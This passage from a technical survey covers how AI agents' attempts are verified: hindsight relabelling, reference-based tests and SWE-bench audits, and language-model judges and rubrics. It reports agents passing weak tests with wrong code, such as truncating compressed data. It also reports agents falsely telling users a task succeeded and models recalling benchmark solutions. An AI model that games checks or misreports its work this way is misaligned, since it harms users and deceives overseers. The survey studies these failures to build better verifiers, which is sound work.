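### Relabelling an attempt with the goal it reached

All of these detectors compare an attempt with its assigned task, whereas hindsight relabelling replaces that task with one the attempt did accomplish. If the assistant drags the meeting to Wednesday instead of the assigned day, the recording becomes a successful example of moving it to Wednesday. "Hindsight Experience Replay" (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced the idea for robots that must reach many goals. The method lets an agent learn from a success-or-failure reward even when it rarely reaches the goal it was given.

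*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language-model agents. Its method, Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), gives a larger model the complete record of an attempt and a description of the valid kinds of goal. The larger model lists every goal the agent achieved, including any it reached on the way to the assigned one. For each goal, HSL cuts the record at the step where the agent reached it, and it discards attempts in which the agent achieved no goal.

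An attempt at one task is often a roundabout way of doing another, so the larger model also marks which actions were relevant to the new goal. The agent trains only on those. HSL samples each relabelled recording with a weight of

(n/T)^0.8 · n,

where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the total number. Five relevant actions out of five have a weight of 5, while five out of ten have a weight of about 2.9. This favours efficient solutions to longer tasks. The agent trains on ordinary demonstrations at the same time, which keeps training stable.

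The agent had one billion parameters and the relabeller had 70 billion. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, adding HSL to ordinary fine-tuning raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 78.4% to 97.8%. The 70-billion-parameter model solved only 20.9% of these tasks when it acted as the agent, which supports the view that recognising what an attempt achieved is easier than achieving it. The gains were smaller where attempts had fewer possible outcomes. Success at crafting items in a Minecraft-like environment rose from 70.0% to 75.1%, and the average score on a shopping task rose from 63.8 to 67.0.

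Relabelling only the final goals of failed attempts worked much worse, reaching 70.2% in the unfamiliar rooms. This matters for the calendar developer, who does not know which attempts failed. HSL processes every attempt without using a reward, so a saved form entry could become a demonstration of moving a meeting to Thursday, even though nobody demonstrated how to use the form.

The new labels can still be wrong. Li and colleagues checked 200 by hand and found 180 correct. In one error, the agent cooled a tomato using the fridge, and the relabeller labelled this as putting a cool tomato in the fridge, which the agent never did. The relabelled data are also skewed towards goals that are easy to reach by accident. When the agent had only 800 ordinary demonstrations, tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabelled data, and the agent succeeded at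 only about 55% of those tasks.

HSL also treats every achieved goal as worth learning. If the assistant cancels the wrong meeting, the recording becomes a correct example of cancelling that meeting. The example is useful if someone may later make that request. Li and colleagues warn, however, that some accidental goals may be worthless or harmful, and suggest screening them.

### Where the end state misleads

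A failed attempt can end in a state that looks like success, as with the unsaved forms. A robot can also make all the right movements to wipe a table but leave the stain. Liang and colleagues collected failures in which the robot made the right motions without the required effect, or broke part of the instruction, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. VLAC-Cut, TOPReward and one version of a model called VLAC gave at least half of these failures scores as high as that of a typical completed attempt. General-purpose models detected dropped objects far more often than wrong destinations, because a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction.

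Training on such a reward can make the problem worse. Liang and colleagues cite CriticHack, a 2026 study in which training against a fixed learned reward could increase both successful attempts and attempts that used the wrong object.

The deciding evidence may also be out of view. More than a third of the single-camera recordings in the robot benchmark did not show enough to judge the task fully, and none of the 27 evaluators could report that the evidence was insufficient. When no part of the task was visible, most of the evaluators that compared two frames at a time still reported progress. All five tested models designed for multiple cameras did better with one poor view plus two others than with a single good view. Judges that see only screenshots of a computer task can miss evidence in the same way. For the calendar, the server's record can provide that evidence, as extra cameras do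 for robots.

An agent may cause damage that does not appear in the final state, or appears only in a part that the comparison ignores. Suppose the assistant deletes a colleague's appointment to free the Thursday slot. A classifier that checks only the requested meeting cannot distinguish this attempt from a harmless one. Liang and colleagues also cite real-robot experiments by Tian and colleagues, in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected. Whoever defines the task can decide whether the path should count, but a detector given only the final state cannot take the path into account.

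Conversely, a correct result may look unlike every example, sometimes because the final screen depends on the route taken. Dragging the meeting leaves the month view open, while saving the form may leave the meeting's details on screen. A classifier trained on screenshots of the month view could therefore reject every meeting moved with the form, even though the developer chose end states to avoid judging the route. This is easier to fix than a missing demonstration, because someone can open the finished calendar on several pages and save a screenshot of each without moving the meeting again.

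## Tests and state checks written from one reference solution

If an attempt runs on a machine that the developer controls, a program can inspect the result directly instead of judging it from pictures. For example, it can run the changed code, query a calendar server or open a saved file. Most benchmarks for coding and computer-use agents determine success this way. Whoever decides what the program checks usually starts from a single correct solution, called the reference solution.

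### What the programs check

Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, is built from a GitHub issue (a written report of a problem) in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code change that fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the tests that came with that change become the verifier. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether a change has broken something else. The agent receives the issue and the old code but never sees the tests. Its code change, called a patch, succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

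Other benchmarks inspect the state the agent leaves at the end of a task. τ-bench, which simulates customer-service desks, compares the database at the end of a conversation with a stored copy of the correct result. OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a desktop computer, uses a separate script for each task to examine the machine after the agent stops.

Suppose the calendar developer writes one check of each kind from a single recorded drag. Saving the form also adds an empty "location" field to the meeting's record. Dragging doesn't add this field, and nobody cares whether it's there.

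| Check | Saved form entry | Unsaved form entry | Drag that also deletes a colleague's appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that the program used the drag function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Comparison of the whole database with a stored copy | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Script that reads the meeting's stored date | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Correct verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A check is too strict if it rejects anything in the success set, and too lenient if it accepts anything outside it. The test for the drag function has both faults. Comparing the agent's final database with the reference solution's allows any route, but it defines success as matching one end state, including its incidental details.

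### Tests that encode the original fix

One SWE-bench task begins with a user's report that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores its "copy" setting. The project's developers decided to retire the setting and to warn anyone who used it. The hidden test requires the exact text of that warning. The report doesn't mention a warning, and the developers settled on the wording in a discussion that the agent cannot read.

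In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers rating each one. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might unfairly reject valid solutions. A task was counted if even one of its three raters judged the problem severe, so this figure is probably too high. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for this and other faults, and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

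Some overly strict tests remained even after this screening. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked features missing from the task description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

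A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, illustrates the first fault. Pylint includes a component called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declared a variable "a" as text but gave it an empty default value, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". The original fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, the import fails, none of the tests in that file run, and the patch fails.

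A task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, shows the second fault. The original code change fixed three issues in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose them because o3 often failed them, and tests that reject correct work cause such failures. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also notes that such a sample is informative about how evaluations go wrong, but that estimating how often they do would take a representative sample. If the reviewers were right about all of the roughly 82 tasks they judged flawed, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have material flaws. The audit gives no estimate for the other 362.

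A strict test can also reward an agent for remembering the reference solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter in the web framework Django, called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the recollection that Django might have added the parameter around version 4.1. All the frontier models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

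### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents then investigated each one repeatedly, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the 286 tasks, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

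The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first view from the task itself. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected, so both counts omit any faults in those tasks. The reviews also differed on the type of fault. The engineers chose thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted process.

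Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. Frontier models' pass rate on the full benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little make some broken tasks easier to pass, and an agent may sometimes guess a detail that a strict test requires.

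### Desktop scripts that reject correct work

Scripts that check the final state, not the agent's steps, should be better at recognising success by an unfamiliar route. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested this on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks. They first reviewed every attempt the scripts had passed and found no false positives. Two researchers who work on such agents then reviewed the attempts the scripts had marked as failures. One identified 37 successes among them and the other 35, and they agreed on 34.

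The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed the scripts' checks on about 202 tasks, or 55.9%. Adding the 34 successes that both reviewers agreed the scripts had missed raises its success rate to about 65%. The scripts therefore had a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.86 on these attempts. Cui and colleagues kept the script's verdict whenever the two reviewers disagreed, so the scripts may have missed slightly more successes.

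One task was to change the Chrome browser's language to Korean. The agent did this with typed commands instead of Chrome's settings menu, and the checking script marked the attempt as a failure. Cui and colleagues attribute the error to a script that allowed for only one solution. Even a script that never examines the agent's actions can reject a solution if it looks for the result in one place and the solution stores it in another.

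In another task, the agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The script accepted several names, including "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but not the agent's choice, "Mount Huashan.jpg". A third task asked for a new column in a table with columns A and B. The agent used column D, but the script checked only column C. This case is less clear, since many people would expect the new column to go next to the old ones.

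Missed successes also distort comparisons between verifiers. Cui and colleagues built an automatic verifier that can inspect the machine. Its precision was 79.2% when measured against the scripts' verdicts and 94.0% against human labels. The gap was larger for a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with precision of 61.9% against the scripts and 88.5% against human labels. A developer who trusted the scripts would have penalised the verifier for recognising real successes. AgentRewardBench's rule-based scores for web agents also tend to miss successes.

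### Tests that let wrong work pass

Developers write the tests that accompany a code change to confirm that the change works, and they have little reason to anticipate every wrong alternative. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two resulting weaknesses. Some tests never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but check the result only superficially. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%).

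Some of those rejections could be errors, because the researchers used the reference solution to generate the new tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that they inspected all 500 tasks and found 53, about a tenth, with new tests that were too strict because they were tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections.

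Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, try to avoid this by taking requirements from the task description and using the reference solution only as a check. A language model breaks the description into separate requirements, examines a patch that passed the benchmark, and writes tests for any requirement the patch may have missed. A new test counts against the patch only if it meets all of these conditions:

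- It checks something that the task requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The patch fails it.

A second model then checks the tests against the description and removes any that test behaviour it doesn't require. Without this step, a test could satisfy the other two conditions just by checking an accidental detail of the reference solution.

The method found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%, broke a requirement of their task.

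| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share that broke a requirement | Original success rate | Rate after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |

DeepSWE dominates the overall figure, and the share for the other four benchmarks together is about 19%. DeepSWE's result is still surprising, because its developers wrote the tasks from scratch and gave them tests that check behaviour, specifically to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old code changes.

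In one DeepSWE attempt, the program had to produce compressed data, and the official tests checked only that the result was shorter than a compressed baseline. The agent's code cut bytes off the end of the data whenever it was not already shorter. It passed, although the truncated data could not be decompressed. Another patch let a program assign new values to every second item of a list, or to a list in reverse order. It passed the official tests, which always took the new values from a separate list, but failed when the values came from the list being changed.

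These corrected success rates exclude wrongly accepted attempts but still count wrongly rejected ones as failures. Yao and colleagues assume that a benchmark's tests never check more than the task description requires, but OpenAI's audits show that this is false for many tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Their 74.4% for SWE-bench Verified therefore corrects only for tests that check too little.

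The verdicts also depend on how strictly an auditor reads the description. In a version of the method that needs less auditing, Yao and colleagues audited a few attempts per task and reran the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, this version rejected 1,863 attempts, while the full audit rejected 1,265. The full audit rejected only 49% of those 1,863 attempts. They attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. One reader may think a description implies a requirement that another considers optional, and a shared test applies a single reading to every attempt.

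### Finding strict tests without engineers

Human audits are expensive to repeat for every benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses two language models instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model is given the task description and the tests, but not the reference solution. It judges whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write if they knew the project but had not seen the tests or the original fix. Scores run from 1, for tests that check what the description states, to 4, for tests that depend on how the original developer wrote the fix. The method flags a task only if both models score it 3 or 4.

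Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on tasks whose tests were known to be strict or sound. For the strict cases, they used tasks that earlier human audits had identified. For the sound cases, they used tasks that human reviewers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, with differing patches. On tasks they had not used to develop the instructions, the method flagged 100 of 112 strict cases and 4 of 94 sound ones. These were clear cases, so its accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

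Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The 23% is consistent with OpenAI's audit, which implies a rate of at least 16%. The 35% is harder to compare with OpenAI's 30%, which also includes thin tests. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The judging cost $94 in total.

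### Loosening a test without emptying it

A low success rate could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests wherever the description left a choice open, then regraded patches that had failed only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. The loosened tests had to fail on the unfixed code, pass the reference solution and still pass the patches that had originally solved the task. The model produced acceptable tests for 93 of 108 tasks and left the rest unchanged. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

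Loosening any test will let more patches pass, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had failed those tests, 29% passed the loosened versions. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. When the model could decline to loosen a test and couldn't see the judges' findings, it left the tests unchanged in all 79 unflagged tasks but loosened them in 82 of the 108 flagged ones. This is some evidence that the flags were correct, but it isn't fully independent, because the same model was one of the two judges.

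One of the better repairs was to a test for Django's login form, where the username field had lost its maximum length in the page's HTML. The original test looked inside the program for the number 255, so it failed some patches that stored the limit as the text "255", even though they produce the same web page. The new test checks the page itself, so it still requires the maximum length but accepts either way of storing it. Of the 23 regraded patches, 22 passed.

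Another repair made the test too loose. A user wanted pylint to stop storing data in an old folder and follow a published standard, and the issue named the new location. The original test required a different folder, and none of the top 30 submissions passed. The repaired test accepts almost any folder path that includes the name "pylint", so all 30 now pass, including one that uses the location in the issue. But a patch that stored the data in a temporary folder would pass too. The safeguards missed this because they tried the new test on unfixed code and correct patches, but not on plausible wrong patches.

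If every newly passing patch counted as a success, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the submissions would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits, since some of the patches may be wrong in ways the loosened tests no longer check.

### Using more than one reference

Developers can also write a check from several correct solutions. This helps with the alternatives they collect, but OSWorld-Verified's list of names for Mount Hua shows how easily they can miss one. Several references may be more useful for testing the check than for defining success, because a check that rejects any of them is too strict. The references need to be chosen without using the check itself. Patches that already passed a strict test cannot reveal that it is strict, because they all have whatever detail it requires.

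Testing the check on wrong attempts is just as necessary. For the calendar, the developer could write a check that the server has the meeting on Thursday and that every other appointment is unchanged, ignoring the "location" field. A saved form entry should pass, while an unsaved one and a drag that deletes a colleague's appointment should fail. Running all three through the check takes seconds and would expose every error in the table of calendar checks. However, the developer has to do this while the calendar account still exists, and must already have thought of the deleted appointment.

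## Language-model judges that read the trajectory

Unlike the tests and scripts above, a language-model judge needs only the instruction and the recording, so the calendar developer could run one on all 100 attempts even after the test account is gone. It also needs no demonstrations, and if it can tell from the recording that the meeting is now on Thursday, it can accept a saved form entry (route B) as well as a drag (route A).

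### What a judge reads and what it returns

A recording can include the goal, every action, the agent's written reasoning, a screenshot for each step and the agent's final answer. It may also include each page's accessibility tree, a text outline of the buttons, fields and labels on the page. This is often too much for a model to read at once, so the designer has to decide what to leave out. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, tested 12 judges of web agents, based on three designs:

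- Agent Eval Refine reads the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the final page as either a screenshot or a written caption.
- NNetNav reads a summary of how the pages changed during the attempt and gives a rating from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as success.
- Lù and colleagues' own "simplified judge" reads the reasoning and actions, plus either the final screenshot or the final accessibility tree. It answers three yes-or-no questions, on whether the attempt succeeded, whether it risked side effects and whether the agent repeated itself without making progress.

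More input did not always help. When GPT-4o mini served as the simplified judge, 64.5% of the attempts it accepted were real successes if it was given the final screenshot, and 62.1% if it was also given the accessibility tree.

For training, the verdict replaces the true outcome Y(τ), with 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. A developer can use these numbers as rewards, or train the agent to imitate only the accepted attempts.

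### Rules miss successes and judges accept failures

To measure precision and recall, Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five web benchmarks. A second expert relabelled one agent's attempts on one benchmark, and the two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The table compares some of the judges with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
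|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Simplified judge, GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simplified judge, Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Agent Eval Refine, screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The GPT-4o judge had the highest precision of the 12 judges, but about three in ten of the attempts it accepted were failures. The experts judged 356 of the 1,302 attempts successful, or about 27%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would contain 273 successes. The rules would reject about 120 of these and accept 30 failures, while the GPT-4o judge would reject 46 successes and accept 98 failures. The two would make about the same number of mistakes, but the judge would accept about three times as many failures.

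The rules often reject an answer because of its wording. In one task, an agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the park's name on its own.

The judges' errors often came from trusting the agent's account. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal. In another task, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted it.

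Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts' labels put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%. The rules underestimated both rates, at 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge overestimated them, at 50.0% and 52.6%. Both methods therefore ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, the reverse of the experts' ranking.

The experts' labels are also open to dispute. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft annotator re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had passed and would have failed eight of them. If the original labels were too generous, the true precision of both the rules and the judges is lower than the table shows.

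Newer models are accurate at judging single answers. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 chose the better of two answers 94.7% of the time on JudgeBench, a test of correctness. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when allowed to reason first. Eleven of 14 cheaper models, which return probabilities without writing text, scored 90.3% to 93.4% when given a reference answer from GPT-5.6. But a reference answer is less useful when a task has many valid results, and an agent's final message may describe something that never happened.

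### Agents that claim success without achieving it

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a failed attempt a "false success" if the agent claims to have finished. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the database has no record of one. The ten attempts in the calendar example that left the form unsaved would be false successes if the assistant ended each one by saying it had moved the meeting, and a judge that relied on these claims would accept all ten.

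Advani studied 9,876 customer-service attempts by eight model families on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench that also checks the final database. In 616 (36%) of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed success at the end. In another 753, it admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer to a person, and the rest were unclear. Advani labelled the closing messages by matching phrases, and a manual check of 200 messages confirmed 91.5% of their labels.

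The share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without a check of whether it had. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, only 3% of failures involved a false claim of success. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but one such group of tasks is not enough to rule out other explanations.

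Advani then tested whether five models could tell false successes from real ones, using five prompts. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed, and scored 0.63 when given the full task specification. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated attempts with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher than attempts that admitted failure.

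A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did better. Advani trained it on labelled attempts, and it scored about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. But its score fell to 0.69 or less when it trained on airline tasks and judged retail ones, or the reverse. The calendar developer has no labelled outcomes to train such a classifier on.

Two of Advani's other comparisons overstate the classifier's advantage. When each method flagged a tenth of the attempts for review, the classifier reportedly caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test data and about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the attempts.

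The other comparison uses AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, and tests how well each method separates false successes from failures that the agent admitted. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. Because every attempt in both groups had failed, a judge that correctly rejected them all with the same confidence would score 0.5.

### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, released in April 2026, treats the screenshots as better evidence than the agent's account. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes its main stages:

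1. A language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, from the instruction alone. In an early version, the same step wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to write criteria that the attempt would satisfy.
2. The verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few for that criterion. Important evidence from the middle of a long attempt can therefore reach the later stages.
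3. It extracts evidence from those screenshots and removes criteria that turned out not to apply. If the instruction allows non-organic blueberries only when organic ones are unavailable, the rubric must not require both.
4. It scores the criteria from the agent's actions and text, then again with the screenshots. If the two disagree, the screenshots take precedence.
5. It searches the attempt for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate. In one case, the user wanted a comparison of delivery options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in a shopping cart.
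6. It returns a process score and a separate verdict on the outcome.

The process score is

r_proc = points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome verdict is 1 if the user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. If a login page blocks an agent that was never given a password, the agent can get a full process score, while the outcome is still a failure. A developer who trained on the process score alone would reward a reasonable effort that left the meeting on Tuesday.

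This checking takes a lot of computation. One typical attempt with 47 screenshots required 65 calls to a language model. But the checks can find errors that a person would probably miss. In one attempt, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper, but the paper's abstract, visible in a screenshot, gave 2.8%.

Microsoft's researchers compared the verifier with two earlier judges on 140 attempts that their own annotators had labelled. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of failures that a judge accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of successes that it rejected.

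| Judge | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

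κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. The published rates imply that the 140 attempts included about 81 successes and 59 failures. The Universal Verifier accepted about 55 of the successes and at most one or two failures, and agreed with the annotators 81% of the time. Unrelated labels would agree about 48% of the time, so κ is about 0.63, close to the reported average of 0.64.

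Switching the earlier judges to GPT-5.2 made them stricter, but their κ stayed well below 0.64, which suggests that much of the verifier's advantage comes from its design.

The paper also reports that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, but it bases this on labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. On these labels, which covered a second set of 106 attempts, κ was 0.58 between the verifier and the annotators, and 0.53 to 0.57 between pairs of annotators. The annotators' earlier, independent labels gave a κ of only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that they had passed.

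After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 individual verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes corrected real oversights; for example, one annotator had passed an attempt in which the agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The experiment cannot separate these effects, so the independent labels are the fairer test of agreement.

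### Invented criteria

A judge can reject a correct attempt because its rubric contains requirements that were not in the task. Microsoft researchers call these "phantom criteria". One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric added points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. One attempt earned 5 out of 9 points under this rubric and failed, but earned 5 out of 6 and passed under a rubric without those three additions.

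The same thing could happen to route B without any demonstration. Suppose the calendar rubric gives one point each for choosing the right meeting, putting it on Thursday and saving the change. The model that writes the rubric adds a point for showing the updated month view and another for telling the user the new time. The assistant says nothing at the end of either attempt. A drag leaves the month view open and earns 4 points out of 5, while a saved form entry leaves the meeting's details open and earns 3. If the pass mark is 0.8, the judge passes the drag and fails the form entry, which is the unfamiliar route.

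To fix this, Microsoft told the model to include only what the task requires, and to score each criterion independently so that one mistake isn't penalized several times. The researchers also found that the verifier was failing attempts over trivial matters, such as an unsupported remark that most courses on a website were free to audit, so they added a rule to separate minor complaints from critical failures. A coding agent later refined the verifier's prompts. Its most effective change was to give the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the score was 95% or more, that step had to identify a specific critical problem before it could fail the attempt.

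The model writes the rubric before it is given the attempt, so the rubric has to describe success in a way that holds for any route the agent might take. The criterion "the meeting is on Thursday" does this, but "the agent drags the meeting to Thursday" would fail an agent that moved the meeting another way.

### Who bears each error

When a judge accepts a failure, it usually harms the user, whose task is still not done. When it rejects a success, the developer loses a good training example and underestimates the agent. On Microsoft's 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier's verdicts imply a success rate of about 40%, while the annotators' verdicts put it at 58%. If the rejected successes mostly use the same method, users may be harmed too, because training can steer the agent away from a method that would have worked for them.

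The choice of model affects which error is more common. Microsoft's researchers had several models score the same rubrics. GPT-5.2 accepted none of the failures but rejected 28% of the successes. GPT-5.1 accepted 12% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes. At those rates, GPT-5.2 would reject about 11 successes among the 100 calendar attempts, while GPT-5.1 would reject about six successes and accept about seven failures.

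GPT-5.1 had a higher κ than GPT-5.2 (0.74 compared with 0.68), but κ doesn't reflect how much harm each type of error does. A developer choosing examples for the assistant to imitate might prefer GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 would be better for finding new routes, as long as someone reviewed the attempts it accepted. The developer would have to measure recall separately for each route to learn whether a judge rejects unfamiliar routes more often than familiar ones, because overall error rates can't show this.

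### Tuning a rubric on labelled outcomes

Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce false positives by revising a judge's rubric against attempts with known outcomes. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a general rubric and has the judge apply it to a few labelled attempts. A language model reads the cases the judge got wrong, together with their true outcomes, and proposes a new rubric. The method keeps the rubric whose judgements best match the labels on a separate set of attempts. The judge's parameters never change, and evaluating an attempt with the finished rubric takes only one call.

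Quinn and colleagues used 85 labelled attempts from τ-bench to revise the rubric and 26 to choose between versions. The chosen rubric had five criteria:

- The agent verified the customer's identity.
- It found the customer's order.
- It fulfilled the request and got the customer's confirmation.
- Its tools ran without errors.
- It communicated clearly.

On 62 new attempts, the revised rubric accepted six of the 52 failures, a third fewer than the nine accepted by the original. The paper describes this as roughly half as many. In one of the three failures that only the revised rubric caught, a booking tool had reported that the payment amounts did not add up, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded.

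The evidence for a general improvement is weak. The difference in overall agreement could be due to chance (p = 0.248), and both rubrics rejected eight of the ten successes. A judge that rejected everything would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the revised rubric. Quinn and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and judge, and a stronger judge might apply the same rubric better.

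Revising criteria against labelled outcomes doesn't necessarily remove the invented ones. The rule about tool errors could fail an agent that hit an error, corrected it and finished the job. Only 12 of the 85 attempts used for revision succeeded, so a criterion could fit all 12 and still exclude a valid route that none of them took.

### Judges that inspect the result themselves

A judge can check the result directly instead of relying on the agent's account of it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested this approach on 516 attempts at 155 tasks involving web searches, files and databases, and office documents. The judge could run its own searches, query the database or open the document. For the database and desktop tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state. Replaying the actions could help the calendar developer, whose test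 account is gone, if someone had kept a copy of the original calendar.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall so that a judge needs both to score well.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

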